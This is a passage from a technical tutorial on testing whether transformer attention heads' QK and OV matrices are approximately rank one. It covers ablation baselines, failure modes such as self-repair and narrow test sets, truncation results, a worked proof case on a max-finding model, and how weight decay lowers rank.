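W_K1 = W_K @ outer(v1, v1)    # QK matrix becomes s1 * u1 v1^T
W_V1 = W_V @ outer(r1, r1)    # r1: read direction of the OV matrix
```

Using W_K − W_K1 in place of W_K1 gives the remainder. The query bias can stay in place if v₁ comes from the augmented matrix and the key bias is zero. If the directions come from a weighted SVD, the projection is C_k^½ v₁ v₁ᵀ C_k^(−½) instead of v₁ v₁ᵀ.

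A rotary head needs a projection on both the query and key sides, W_Q u₁ u₁ᵀ and W_K v₁ v₁ᵀ, to keep both directions the same at every offset.

Unlike SVD factors, these projections keep the head's original inner coordinates. Sanyal and colleagues use SVD factors and derive a bound on the score error that is the same at every distance. That bound is generally not zero, even when every term is kept.

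Two checks help catch coding errors. First, running the replacement code with all the terms kept should leave the loss unchanged. Second, the original model should have the same loss before and after the experiment. This needs checking because editing weights in place can silently alter the baseline. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* describes checking for this when results on trained models contradicted those of a pilot study.

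Dropping the OV remainder also drops its average output, which acts like a bias. A researcher can either set the remainder's output to zero or replace it with its mean over a sample of text. Using the mean tests whether the head is rank one apart from a constant, which is usually the more interesting claim. For the QK matrix, it is simpler to drop the remainder entirely. Ahmad and colleagues do this when they learn masks over singular directions, because replacing the remainder's scores with scores from another input would add a second similarity measure to the same head.

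Four measurements are worth recording for each run:

- **The attention pattern.** Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical. The share of queries whose most-attended key stays the same is easier to interpret.
- **The head's output.** A changed pattern may not matter if the keys involved carry similar values. The squared error in the output, divided by the output's variance, takes this into account.
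- **The loss.** The increase in average loss shows how much the change matters to prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions also registers changes that happen to leave the loss the same.
- **Task accuracy.** This measurement is coarse, but it is the relevant one if the claim concerns a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

### What to compare the result with

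A loss increase of 0.003 means little without knowing how much the head contributes. Here is an invented head whose QK matrix has been tested in five ways:

| Version of the head | Loss (nats per token) | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.200 | 100% |
| Leading term only | 3.203 | 90% |
| Remainder only | 3.228 | 7% |
| Random rank-one terms, on average | 3.229 | 3% |
| Uniform attention | 3.230 | 0% |

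Uniform attention raises the loss by 0.030 nats, and keeping only the leading term raises it by 0.003, so the leading term recovers 90 per cent of the difference. If uniform attention had raised the loss by only 0.004 nats, the same increase of 0.003 would have meant a recovery of 25 per cent. If uniform attention had not measurably raised the loss, every version would have passed and the test would have given no evidence about rank.

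A QK matrix of zeros produces uniform attention, which makes uniform attention the natural baseline for the QK matrix. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, disables heads this way, giving equal weight to each position up to the current one. But this baseline can be too easy to beat. If a head usually attends to the first token, spreading its attention evenly is a drastic change, and almost any replacement that still gives the first token the most weight will look good by comparison. The head's average attention pattern over many texts is a stricter baseline.

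For the OV matrix and for the combined run, the baseline is to ablate the whole head by replacing its output with zeros or with its mean. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model's activations far outside their usual range. Mean ablation removes only the part of the head's output that varies across the sample.

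The baseline therefore depends on the text used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues discuss a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". If the mean comes from sentences of this kind, it can still carry the information that a name should follow, so ablation removes only the information about which name. If the mean comes from general web text, ablation removes both. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They conclude that scores partly reflect these choices. Anyone reporting a rank-one result should state which ablation defines 0 per cent.

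Running the remainder alone tests whether the head needs its leading term. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the same test to circuits (sets of connections that supposedly perform a task) by removing the circuit and checking that accuracy falls close to zero. If the leading term and the remainder each do well alone, then both can do the head's job, or the job hardly matters. If both do badly, the head needs them together, and the rank-one description fails even if the singular values suggest otherwise. The two recovered shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because softmax multiplies the effects of the two parts instead of adding them.

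Random rank-one terms show how much any single direction would recover. They should be built from directions the head can use, for instance W_Qᵀ a and W_Kᵀ b, where a and b are random vectors of length d_head. Their scores should have the same root mean square as the leading term's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of equal size. All 75 beat every random one, which suggests that this comparison is a minimum requirement and cannot separate good descriptions from mediocre ones.

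One more control is worth running because it takes little compute and separates the effect of missing directions from that of weaker scores. Dropping terms usually shrinks the scores, which spreads attention more evenly regardless of which directions remain. Scaling the original scores down to the size of the rank-one scores also spreads attention, but keeps every direction. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* uses a similar control for the value and output weights. Cutting the attention projections in pretrained GPT-2 to an eighth of their rank lowered the effective rank of the token representations at layer 8 from 3.16 to 2.93. Rescaling the full-rank weights to match lowered it only to 3.12, about 17 per cent of the effect. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few sentences and one layer, and the paper elsewhere gives 4.21 for the uncompressed model at that layer.

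### How the test can mislead

A false pass is most likely to come from testing on too narrow a set of prompts. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They took the SVD of the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and kept only the top few directions. With four directions, the simplified model reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it.

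The opposite error also occurred when the attention pattern was replaced with full attention to the highest-scoring key. This simplified model did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than in training, so it made the original look more capable than it was. In models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, the gaps between the simplified and original models were larger for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely and smaller for those that draw on many local clues.

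This failure shows up when the researcher repeats the test on text from a different source. For a more demanding test, the researcher can search a large corpus for the query-key pairs with the largest remainder scores and use the passages that contain them. Alternatively, the researcher can limit the claim to the inputs tested. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does this for heads in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla that help pick the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Its low-rank queries and keys came only from the final token and the answer labels, so the experimenters replaced the attention pattern only at the final token. The low-rank attention had the same effect as the full-rank version, which supports a claim about how the heads behave on multiple-choice questions, but not about how they behave in general.

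Later components can also mask the effect of changing a head by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout (random deletions during training that might encourage such backups). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found partial compensation for many heads in later layers. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* traces 39 per cent of the compensation for three name-copying heads to two later heads. These two normally lower the scores of words that earlier heads have promoted, so they subtract less when the earlier heads promote those words less.

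Later heads can compensate for what the rank-one version loses, which hides its error. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the correct token and its rank-one version adds only 1. If later heads make up 0.9 of the difference, the final logit falls by only 0.1 and the replacement looks nearly perfect. Comparing the head's direct contribution to the logits before and after the replacement reveals the error, as does holding the later components' outputs at their original values during the run. Compensation also makes ablating the whole head look less harmful, so the measured share of the head's effect that the rank-one version recovers can be too high or too low.

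Average loss hides rare failures. If a head matters for one token in a thousand and the rank-one version raises the loss by 2 nats there, the average rises by only 0.002 nats. Sorting tokens by their increase in loss and reading the worst few dozen in context helps find these failures. If those tokens have something in common, such as being closing brackets or repeated surnames, the part of the head that the rank-one version leaves out probably has a specific function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* addresses a related problem by measuring each head only on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect is largest, and the same selection makes a rank-one test more sensitive.

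When a researcher replaces many heads at once, the combined loss can also exceed the sum of the separate losses. Sanyal and colleagues truncated the QK matrices of ViT-B, an image classifier, three layers at a time. Accuracy fell by 3.9, 3.2, 3.1 and 9.5 percentage points for the four groups of layers, or 19.6 in total. Truncating all twelve layers together lowered accuracy by 33.2 points, from 81.08 to 47.89 per cent. In the image segmentation model DPT-Large, however, the joint loss was close to the sum of the separate ones.

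The errors of heads in the same layer can also compound. Wong and colleagues fit each head separately because, they argue, the squared error in a layer's output is at most the sum of its heads' squared errors. This is true if the heads' errors are unrelated, but if they all point the same way, the layer's squared error exceeds that sum by a factor equal to the number of heads. Testing a claim that several heads are rank one therefore requires a run with all of them replaced at once, as well as a separate run for each.

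### What truncation does to trained heads

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CLOVER*, applied an unweighted SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 XL and removed the same number of terms from each, without retraining. The table gives their perplexities on the WikiText-2 test set, with the corresponding increase in loss:

| Terms kept per head (of 64) | Perplexity | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
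|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.78 | – |
| 56 | 15.89 | 0.07 |
| 48 | 17.45 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 20.95 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 35.12 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 85.25 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 187.4 | 2.54 |

Not all heads in this model have 48 expendable terms, let alone 63. Fine-tuning the attention layers after the deepest cut brought perplexity back down to 20.99, but this doesn't show that the original heads could do without those terms, because the retrained heads may do something different.

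The QK matrices could be truncated more than the OV matrices. In the speech recognition model Whisper, Meng and colleagues removed the terms with strengths near zero, which made up 56 per cent of the QK parameters and 37 per cent of the OV parameters. The model's transcript of a sample recording then contained one error.

Choosing terms by their effect on real inputs helps a lot but does not bring whole models near rank one. When Wong and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the dimensions in MPT-7B's heads, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 849 with their weighted method and 14,434 with CLOVER. In the larger MPT-30B, the figures were 47 and 1,524.

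Sanyal and colleagues measure more directly which QK terms real inputs use. Their method, SVD-Attention, ranks the terms by singular value and token variance, then keeps the fewest terms in each head that account for a share 1 − ε of the total. They tested it on RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage. In the last four layers, ε = 0.3 left an average of 29 of the 64 terms. The F1 score fell only from 83.01 to 82.85.

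Ranking terms by singular value alone did much worse than the data-aware ranking in some layers. In layers 4 to 7 of the same model, on questions about news articles, it scored 20.73 even though it kept about ten more terms per head. The data-aware ranking scored 59.77, and the unmodified model scored 70.81. In ViT-B the two rankings never differed by more than 0.74 points, so the benefit of the data-aware ranking depends heavily on the model and task.

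The location of the unused terms varied by task. Truncation did the least harm in early to middle layers for text classification, image classification and text generation, and in late layers for question answering and image segmentation. The sample used to choose the terms made little difference. Increasing its size from 100 to 19,548 examples changed the score for RoBERTa's last four layers by at most 0.25. When the terms were chosen on one question-answering dataset and tested on another, truncation still did the least harm in the same layers.

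The same value of ε removes different numbers of terms in different layers, which complicates comparisons between them. In ViT-B, truncating layers 6 to 8 saved 0.76 per cent of the computation. Truncating layers 0 to 2 saved 2.47 per cent, and accuracy was less than one point lower than with layers 6 to 8 truncated. Truncation removed far more terms from the earlier layers and left accuracy nearly the same, so by that standard they were more redundant than layers 6 to 8, which the paper singles out.

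The experiment closest to a rank-one replacement uses DistilBERT, a small text model, to sort film reviews into five levels of sentiment. Sanyal and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 to 1.0 in all six layers, and accuracy fell steadily from 50.5 to 38.2 per cent. By their formula, ε = 1 leaves each head with at most one QK term. These remaining terms may account for much of the difference between 38 per cent and the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but the paper does not report the accuracy with uniform attention, which is needed to check this. If that were also about 38 per cent, the remaining terms would be adding nothing to accuracy, and the classifier would be relying only on averages of its words.

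## A worked case: a small transformer that finds the largest number

Most heads in the truncation experiments needed far more than one term. The heads of a small transformer trained on a single task can come much closer to rank one, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* examines such a case in detail. Its models take a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The researchers chose this toy problem as the simplest setting for asking whether knowing how a model works makes it easier to prove things about the model.

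Each model has one attention layer with one head. It has no feed-forward layers, biases or layer normalisation, so most of the preparation described earlier is unnecessary. The residual stream has length 32 and d_head is also 32, so the architecture doesn't force the QK matrix to have low rank. The model's answer is the number with the highest logit at the last position. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible. On average, the copies are right on 99.92 per cent of all possible lists.

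### Where the head looks

The head's only inputs are embeddings, so token coordinates describe it completely. In these coordinates the QK matrix is a 64 × 64 table of scores, with a row for each number that can come last in the list and a column for each number the head can attend to. The researchers added the last position's embedding to the queries and the average position embedding to the keys, and put the remaining effect of position into a separate matrix. The entries of that matrix average 0.31 score units, and setting them all to zero left the average accuracy at 99.93 per cent. The order of the list therefore makes almost no difference to the head.

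Across the 151 models, the table's first singular value averages about 7,800 and its second about 13. It can have at most 32 nonzero singular values. Even if the other 31 were all as large as the second, the energy share would be

7,800² / (7,800² + 31 × 13²) ≈ 0.9999

The remainder would then have a root mean square of at most 0.2 score units after dividing by √32. All 64 numbers are equally common in the data, so these figures need no further weighting.

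The query-side singular vector is nearly constant. Its entries are all close to 1/8, the value each entry of a length-one vector would have if all 64 were equal. Their reported mean is 0.1243, slightly below 1/8, which implies that entries typically differ from the mean by about 10%. This variation fits the faint bands in the researchers' plot of the scores, where attention is slightly more concentrated on large keys for some query numbers than for others.

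The key-side vector rises steadily with the number. Each step up adds 1.236 score units on average, so each number gets e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the list 12, 41, 40, 7, the head puts 77 per cent of its attention on 41, 23 per cent on 40 and almost none on the other two. A list with three 40s and one 41 is harder, because 41 gets only 53 per cent.

These results support a short account of the QK matrix, in which the head attends most to the largest number in the list, whichever number comes last. Under a rank-one QK matrix, only two keys can receive the most attention, and because the query gains are all positive, it is always the key with the highest score.

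Centring the scores over keys would change little. Sixty-four values that rise in even steps of this size and have a mean of zero form a vector of length about 1.06. A singular vector has length 1, so any offset shared by all keys must be close to zero. Subtracting the mean query, however, would remove about 99 per cent of the leading term's energy, because the gain is nearly constant.

### What the head copies

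The same head's OV matrix is very different. In token coordinates, each entry is the effect of attending to one number on one of the 64 logits. For every number above about 6, the largest entry in its row is the one for the number itself, so attending to 41 raises the logit of 41 most. The other entries are about 22 lower on average.

Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but this matters only when the list contains nothing larger than 6, which happens in about one list in 7,000. Only about 55 of a model's 384,000 training lists would have been like this, which probably explains why training did not correct the problem.

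The researchers describe the matrix as a good approximation to the identity. It resembles the identity in the way that matters for the answer, because almost every number has itself as its top output. A rank-one matrix could not do this, because it would have at most two different top outputs across all inputs. The matrix cannot be close to the identity entry by entry, because the identity on 64 tokens has rank 64 and the residual stream limits this matrix to rank 32.

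The task explains why the two matrices are so different. The head only has to rank the numbers to attend to the largest, and one key score per number is enough for that, but the model must be able to output any of the 64 numbers as the answer.

A rank-one OV matrix could still solve the task if the direct path from the embedding to the output added a quadratic offset to the logits, like the one that lets a query bias avoid the two-winner limit. The trained models don't work this way. Their direct path has entries of only about 2.5 in size, and in the model the researchers examined most closely, it mainly gives slightly higher logits to larger numbers, which are more often the right answer. The OV matrix therefore has to distinguish the numbers by itself.

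The researchers found a shorter way to check the QK matrix, but they had to multiply out the OV matrix in full to establish that it copies correctly. They suggest that a shorter check might need a better method of checking convex hulls, and they link the difficulty to gaps in their understanding of how the matrix copies. A true identity matrix would have a very short description, but it is harder to explain how 64 numbers share 32 dimensions so that each still gets the highest score when it is copied.

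### Turning the finding into a proof

The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible lists. The most direct proof runs the model on every list. This takes about 140 trillion operations for lists of four numbers, but for lists of 20 it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, using knowledge of how the model works.

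The researchers do this safely with **pessimal ablation**. They replace the values of the part of the model that an explanation leaves out with those that would hurt performance most, within limits established from the weights, instead of using zeros or a mean. If the model still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the part's real values. This provides a guarantee, while an ordinary ablation only shows what happens on the inputs tested.

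The rank-one description of the QK matrix enters the proof in this way. The computation works out the leading term exactly and makes a worst-case assumption about the remainder. The simplest limit on the remainder comes from its largest singular value. Dropping the remainder can change the difference between two keys' scores by at most

√2 × σ₂ / √32 ≈ √2 × 13 / 5.7 ≈ 3.3

In a list whose largest number is 41 and whose next largest is 38, the leading term puts 41 ahead by 3 × 1.236 ≈ 3.7 score units, which gives it about 41 times as much attention as 38. The worst-case allowance leaves a guaranteed lead of only 0.4 units, which gives 41 about 1.5 times as much attention as 38. An energy share above 0.9999 can therefore leave considerable doubt about an individual list.

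The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives the average results for five kinds, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two:

| Kind of proof | Certified accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 0.999 | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Group the smaller numbers together | 0.702 | 2 million |
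| The same, with a low-rank QK step | 0.675 | 4 million |
| The same, with each QK factor bounded separately | 0.316 | 2 million |

The second kind of proof relies on softmax producing a weighted average. The researchers prove that a model is right on a list if it is right on all the simpler lists made from that list's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. They then only have to check the simpler lists.

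The third kind saves more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers as equally bad. For the model the researchers examined most closely, attending to the largest number typically favours the right answer by at least 7 logits, while attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. If the smaller number is just below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, so its worst-case contribution is about 13, and the proof fails. If it is three below, the contribution falls to about 1. The proof works best when the largest number is clearly larger than the rest, and it counts closer cases as errors even though the model gets nearly all of them right.

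Adding the low-rank QK step lowers the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.675, a small loss compared with the 25 points lost by grouping the smaller numbers together. The loss is also small in models for longer lists. With 20 numbers, for instance, the certified accuracy falls from 0.561 to 0.547.

These figures are guarantees about the original model, whose accuracy stays at 0.999, not the accuracy of a model with a rank-one replacement. A replacement would probably lose very little accuracy, because a typical error of 0.2 score units is about a sixth of the difference in score between neighbouring numbers.

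At this size, the low-rank step doesn't shorten the proof, because checking the SVD takes more operations than multiplying out such a small matrix. It would shorten the proof if the vocabulary were much larger than the residual stream's dimension, but the OV matrix would still have to be multiplied out in full. The step does reduce the number of values that the proof takes from the weights without explanation, from roughly 8,000 to 4,000.

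Models with a larger σ₁/σ₂ also tend to have tighter bounds. For the strategy that limits the remainder using only its largest singular value, the ratio explains 41 per cent of the variation in the bound between models (R² = 0.41). The researchers take this as a sign that a more faithful description gives a better guarantee. But part of the correlation comes from the strategy itself, because its error limit is proportional to σ₂. The effect is also modest. The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, and in the linear fit, an increase of one standard deviation raises the bound by about 2.6 percentage points. In models with longer lists or a larger vocabulary, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

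### How small errors compound

The last row of the table gives the result for a proof that avoids multiplying the QK factors together. The matrix of token scores is the product of the query embeddings, W_Q, W_K and the key embeddings. Its near-perfect rank-one form is a property of the product as a whole. A shorter proof would inspect each factor only once and combine the results.

The researchers split each embedding matrix into two rank-one pieces and a remainder, and split W_Q and W_K each into one rank-one piece and a remainder. Multiplying out the four factors gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Of these, 35 contain at least one rank-one piece, so they are rank one and take little compute to calculate exactly. The last is the product of the four remainders, and the proof needs a limit on how much it can change the difference between two keys' scores for the same query.

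For one model, the researchers estimated this limit in several ways. Dividing the estimates by √32 converts them to score units. The last column converts these into the number of steps by which the largest number would have to lead to make up for the error:

| Method | Estimate | In score units | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and measure the result | 1.85 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
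| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst | 5.67 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Combine the four largest singular values | 43 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every factor in turn | 97 | 17 | 14 |
| Combine the sizes of all the entries | 2,732 | 483 | 396 |

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs*, a talk about this work, contrast the first and fourth methods, with estimates of about 1.8 and 97. The fourth method applies the following rule to one matrix product after another:

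largest difference within row r of AB ≤ Σ_k |A_rk| × (largest difference within row k of B)

Taking absolute values makes the estimate too large because it discards the signs of the terms. Each entry of a product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have size 1 and random signs, they mostly cancel, and the size of the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7. Without the signs, the bound has to be 32. A product of four matrices involves three such sums, one inside another, so the excess grows at each stage. Here, the final estimate is about 52 times the true value.

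With an error limit of 97, the largest number must lead by about 14 before the proof can guarantee that attention favours it at all. Only about 39 per cent of random lists have a single largest number that far ahead, which roughly explains why the average certified accuracy drops to 0.316. The last method in the table would require a lead of 396, which is impossible with numbers from 0 to 63, so it could certify nothing.

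The researchers call this problem compounding structureless errors. When the part left over looks like noise, they can multiply the matrices and see that the errors in different factors cancel, but they have no short argument for why, and they suspect that often none exists. The lack of a short argument limits what a rank-one finding can guarantee.

The leftover part still has some structure, though. When the researchers replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are larger for large queries and keys. The researchers suggest that this reflects the training data, because when the largest number in a list is high, it usually exceeds the next one by more, so small errors in its score do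 less harm.

In the talk, Gross and colleagues say they could deal with the noise by fine-tuning the model to remove it, replacing strict proof with heuristic arguments, or sampling. They also describe an extension to models that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime. A short proof based on an explanation of these models' feed-forward layer showed that the layer's error was at most 0.6, compared with 0.85 for a baseline, but the measured error was 0.04.

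## What trained models show, and how training itself lowers rank

In the models that find the largest number, the QK matrix is almost exactly rank one because of what the task requires. Heads in language models have less clear-cut functions, and published measurements suggest that their weight matrices are usually far from rank one. The literature can give the opposite impression because the lowest ranks it reports are mostly for activations, the vectors and scores a model computes on a particular text. Training can also lower a matrix's rank for reasons that have little to do with the task.

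### Weight spectra in language models

*Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) counts how many singular components of the QK matrix are needed to reach 90 per cent of its variance, for every head in GPT-2, LLaMA-1B, LLaMA-3B, Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B. In the three models with d_head = 128, the median head needs 66 to 75 components. Random factors of the same shapes would need a little over 100, so training has concentrated the spectra somewhat, but they remain far from a single direction. The paper calls the spectrum flat in all five models.

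However, a component count is a weak test for rank one. Head A from the earlier comparison of measures, with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, needs 48 components to reach 90 per cent of the energy, even though its leading term holds 61 per cent. In a head with 128 dimensions and a count of 70, the leading term can hold as much as 78 per cent of the energy if the other 127 singular values are equal. A flat spectrum rules out such a large share for the typical head, but a median can't rule out a few exceptions in each model. All the models except GPT-2 use rotary encoding, so W_Qᵀ W_K is their QK matrix only at an offset of zero.

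Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the entropy rank of the separate factors W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in GPT-2 small. The mean is fairly close to the maximum of 64 for all four, though some heads fall noticeably below it, particularly in W_O. The entropy ranks of the factors don't determine those of their products.

Indirect evidence about specific heads comes from the coupling coefficient that Wang uses to measure how well one head's output matches what a later head reads. When the output feeds the later head's keys, the coefficient is

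C = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If both matrices are rank one, C is the absolute cosine between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads from its keys. It reaches 1 only if both matrices are rank one and the directions coincide.

GPT-2 small has five well-known induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. They rely on an earlier head, head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the previous token. Wang finds that this head has the strongest key-side coupling to each of them, but C is only 0.087 to 0.103, compared with about 0.04 for two random directions. If all these matrices were rank one, the heads would be passing information through directions that barely overlap. They more likely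 pass it through many directions at once, as one would expect of heads that copy and match tokens.

A behaviour can still depend heavily on a few residual directions. Wang removed two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final output. In six models, this eliminated 82 to 96 per cent of the usual improvement in prediction when a random passage repeats. Removing two random directions had almost no effect. Loss on ordinary text also rose, by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small and 8.6 nats in Pythia-6.9B, so in the larger model the deletion damaged far more than copying. The result shows that many components depend on these two directions, but it doesn't show that any one head reads only them.

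### Activation spectra

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer. They collected 10 million vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracted the mean, and compared them with the outputs of the feed-forward layer (MLP) and with the residual stream. They defined effective rank as the entropy rank computed from unsquared singular values.

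| Activation | Effective rank (share of dimensions) | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Dimensions that recover 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | about 90% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 100% | 96.9% |

The last column compares truncating each activation with removing it entirely. Attention outputs also had the lowest effective rank in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

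An effective rank of 60 per cent is low for a layer, but it is weak evidence that any of the layer's heads are rank one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, each of which can write to 128 dimensions, so together they could fill all 4,096. If k of them had exactly rank-one OV matrices, the layer's output could span at most 4,096 − 127k dimensions. A layer with an effective rank of about 2,460 could therefore have at most 12 such heads, and might have none.

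The low rank can instead come from overlap between heads. If two heads with full-rank OV matrices write to the same 128 dimensions, their combined output has 128 dimensions rather than 256. To find the source, Wang and colleagues split the output's variance along each direction into how much the heads' averaged values vary and how strongly the output matrix W_O amplifies that variation. They conclude that W_O maps the averaged values into fewer dimensions than they occupy, and suggest overlap between heads as an intuitive explanation.

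Attention scores on real text have a much lower rank than the weights that produce them. In the same three models where the median QK matrix needs 66 to 75 components, *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* finds that the scores need 10 or 11, varying by at most about one from text to text. In GPT-2, the weights need 25 times as many components as the scores. Since the weights have at most 64 components, the scores of a typical GPT-2 head must need only two or three to reach 90 per cent.

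This is probably because the scores depend mostly on the few directions along which real residual vectors vary most. Weighting by real inputs can change a spectrum so much for the same reason.

*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) examines 1,776 heads in BERT-base, Pythia-410M and three sizes of GPT-2. For each text, it splits each head's score matrix into an antisymmetric part, which it calls routing, and a symmetric part, which it calls filtering. Over six texts, the routing part had an effective rank of 2.0 to 5.2 in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and 3.8 to 6.2 in BERT.

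These numbers are very low. The lowest possible is 2.0, because the nonzero singular values of an antisymmetric matrix come in equal pairs. A rank-one score matrix a bᵀ generally has a routing part of exactly this rank, (a bᵀ − b aᵀ)/2, but so do many matrices of high rank. For example, adding the identity to a bᵀ makes every token match itself and raises the rank, but leaves the routing part unchanged. A routing rank near two is therefore consistent with a rank-one head but is not evidence for one.

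The choice of measure matters even more after softmax. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) reports a median stable rank of 1.18 for GPT-2's attention patterns on texts of 1,024 tokens, which corresponds to an energy share of about 0.85. The median effective rank of the same patterns is 314. Attention sinks could explain both numbers. If most positions attend mainly to the first token, one large column dominates the pattern, while small differences in the remaining attention spread over hundreds of directions.

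The paper also reports attention patterns generated from the singular values of the real scores alone. These patterns had a median stable rank of 27.5, so the singular values do not by themselves determine how concentrated the attention pattern will be. Much of the concentration in real attention patterns must come from how the scores' singular directions line up with particular tokens or positions.

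Surveys of efficient attention often summarise such results by saying that attention is low rank. For instance, Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) write in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* that the matrices in attention computations often show singular value decay. They want to avoid computing a score for every pair of tokens in a long text, and decay in the matrices computed from the text helps with that whatever the rank of the head's weights.

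No one appears to have published a count of near rank-one heads in models from 2025 or 2026. Judging from older open models, raw QK matrices are probably rarely close to rank one. More may be close after weighting by real inputs, but no one has counted those either. OV matrices have been studied less, and the compression results described earlier suggest that they are usually further from rank one than QK matrices.

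### Weight decay and the sum of singular values

Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing without need. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)

The head's scores depend only on the product W_QK, and many pairs of factors give the same product. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without changing any score, by moving to the pair with the smallest total. To find that total, write the product's SVD as W_QK = U Σ Vᵀ. Then

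Σ_k σ_k = tr((W_Q U)ᵀ (W_K V)) ≤ ‖W_Q U‖ ‖W_K V‖ ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The next holds because the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying by them cannot make a matrix larger. The last is the usual inequality between the product of two numbers and the average of their squares. All three become equalities for the factors W_Q = Σ^½ Uᵀ and W_K = Σ^½ Vᵀ. At the optimum, the penalty is therefore

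λ Σ_k σ_k

This sum, called the nuclear norm, favours low rank because reducing a small singular value lowers the sum as much as reducing a large one by the same amount. Suppose training on the task alone would produce a matrix T with singular values 10, 3, 2 and 1, and the loss is ½‖W_QK − T‖² plus the penalty. The W_QK that minimises this loss has the singular values of T reduced by λ, with any negative results set to zero. With λ = 2.5, the values become 7.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The energy share rises from 0.88 to 0.996, even though the task alone would produce a rank-four matrix.

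A penalty on the squared entries of W_QK itself would shrink all four singular values by the same factor and leave the energy share at 0.88. The tendency toward few directions comes from penalising the factors separately.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers*, prove that the two penalised losses share their local minima, and that they become identical exponentially quickly during training. A short calculation shows why. Let D = W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ measure the imbalance between the factors. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the terms from the task loss cancel in the rate of change of D, which leaves

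dD/dt = −2λD

The imbalance therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt) on any task. Once it is gone, ‖W_Q‖² and ‖W_K‖² both equal Σ_k σ_k, so the pressure towards low rank acts well before training ends. Kim found that the paired projections in public models have nearly equal norms, which is consistent with this, though D = 0 is a much stronger condition than equal norms.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay substantially lowered the rank of both the QK and OV products in language and vision models. This happened even when the model never saw the same example twice, so the effect does not depend on overfitting. They also found that forcing these products to low rank can harm a language model's performance, and that setting weight decay for attention separately from the other layers can improve it. Some low-rank heads may therefore perform worse than heads trained with less decay.

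The identity applies less directly to current models. Optimisers such as AdamW apply weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient step, so they do not exactly minimise the penalised loss. In rotary heads, rotation preserves the norm of W_K, so ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) is still an upper bound on the QK matrix's nuclear norm at every offset, but the same W_Q and W_K usually can't reach equality at all offsets at once.

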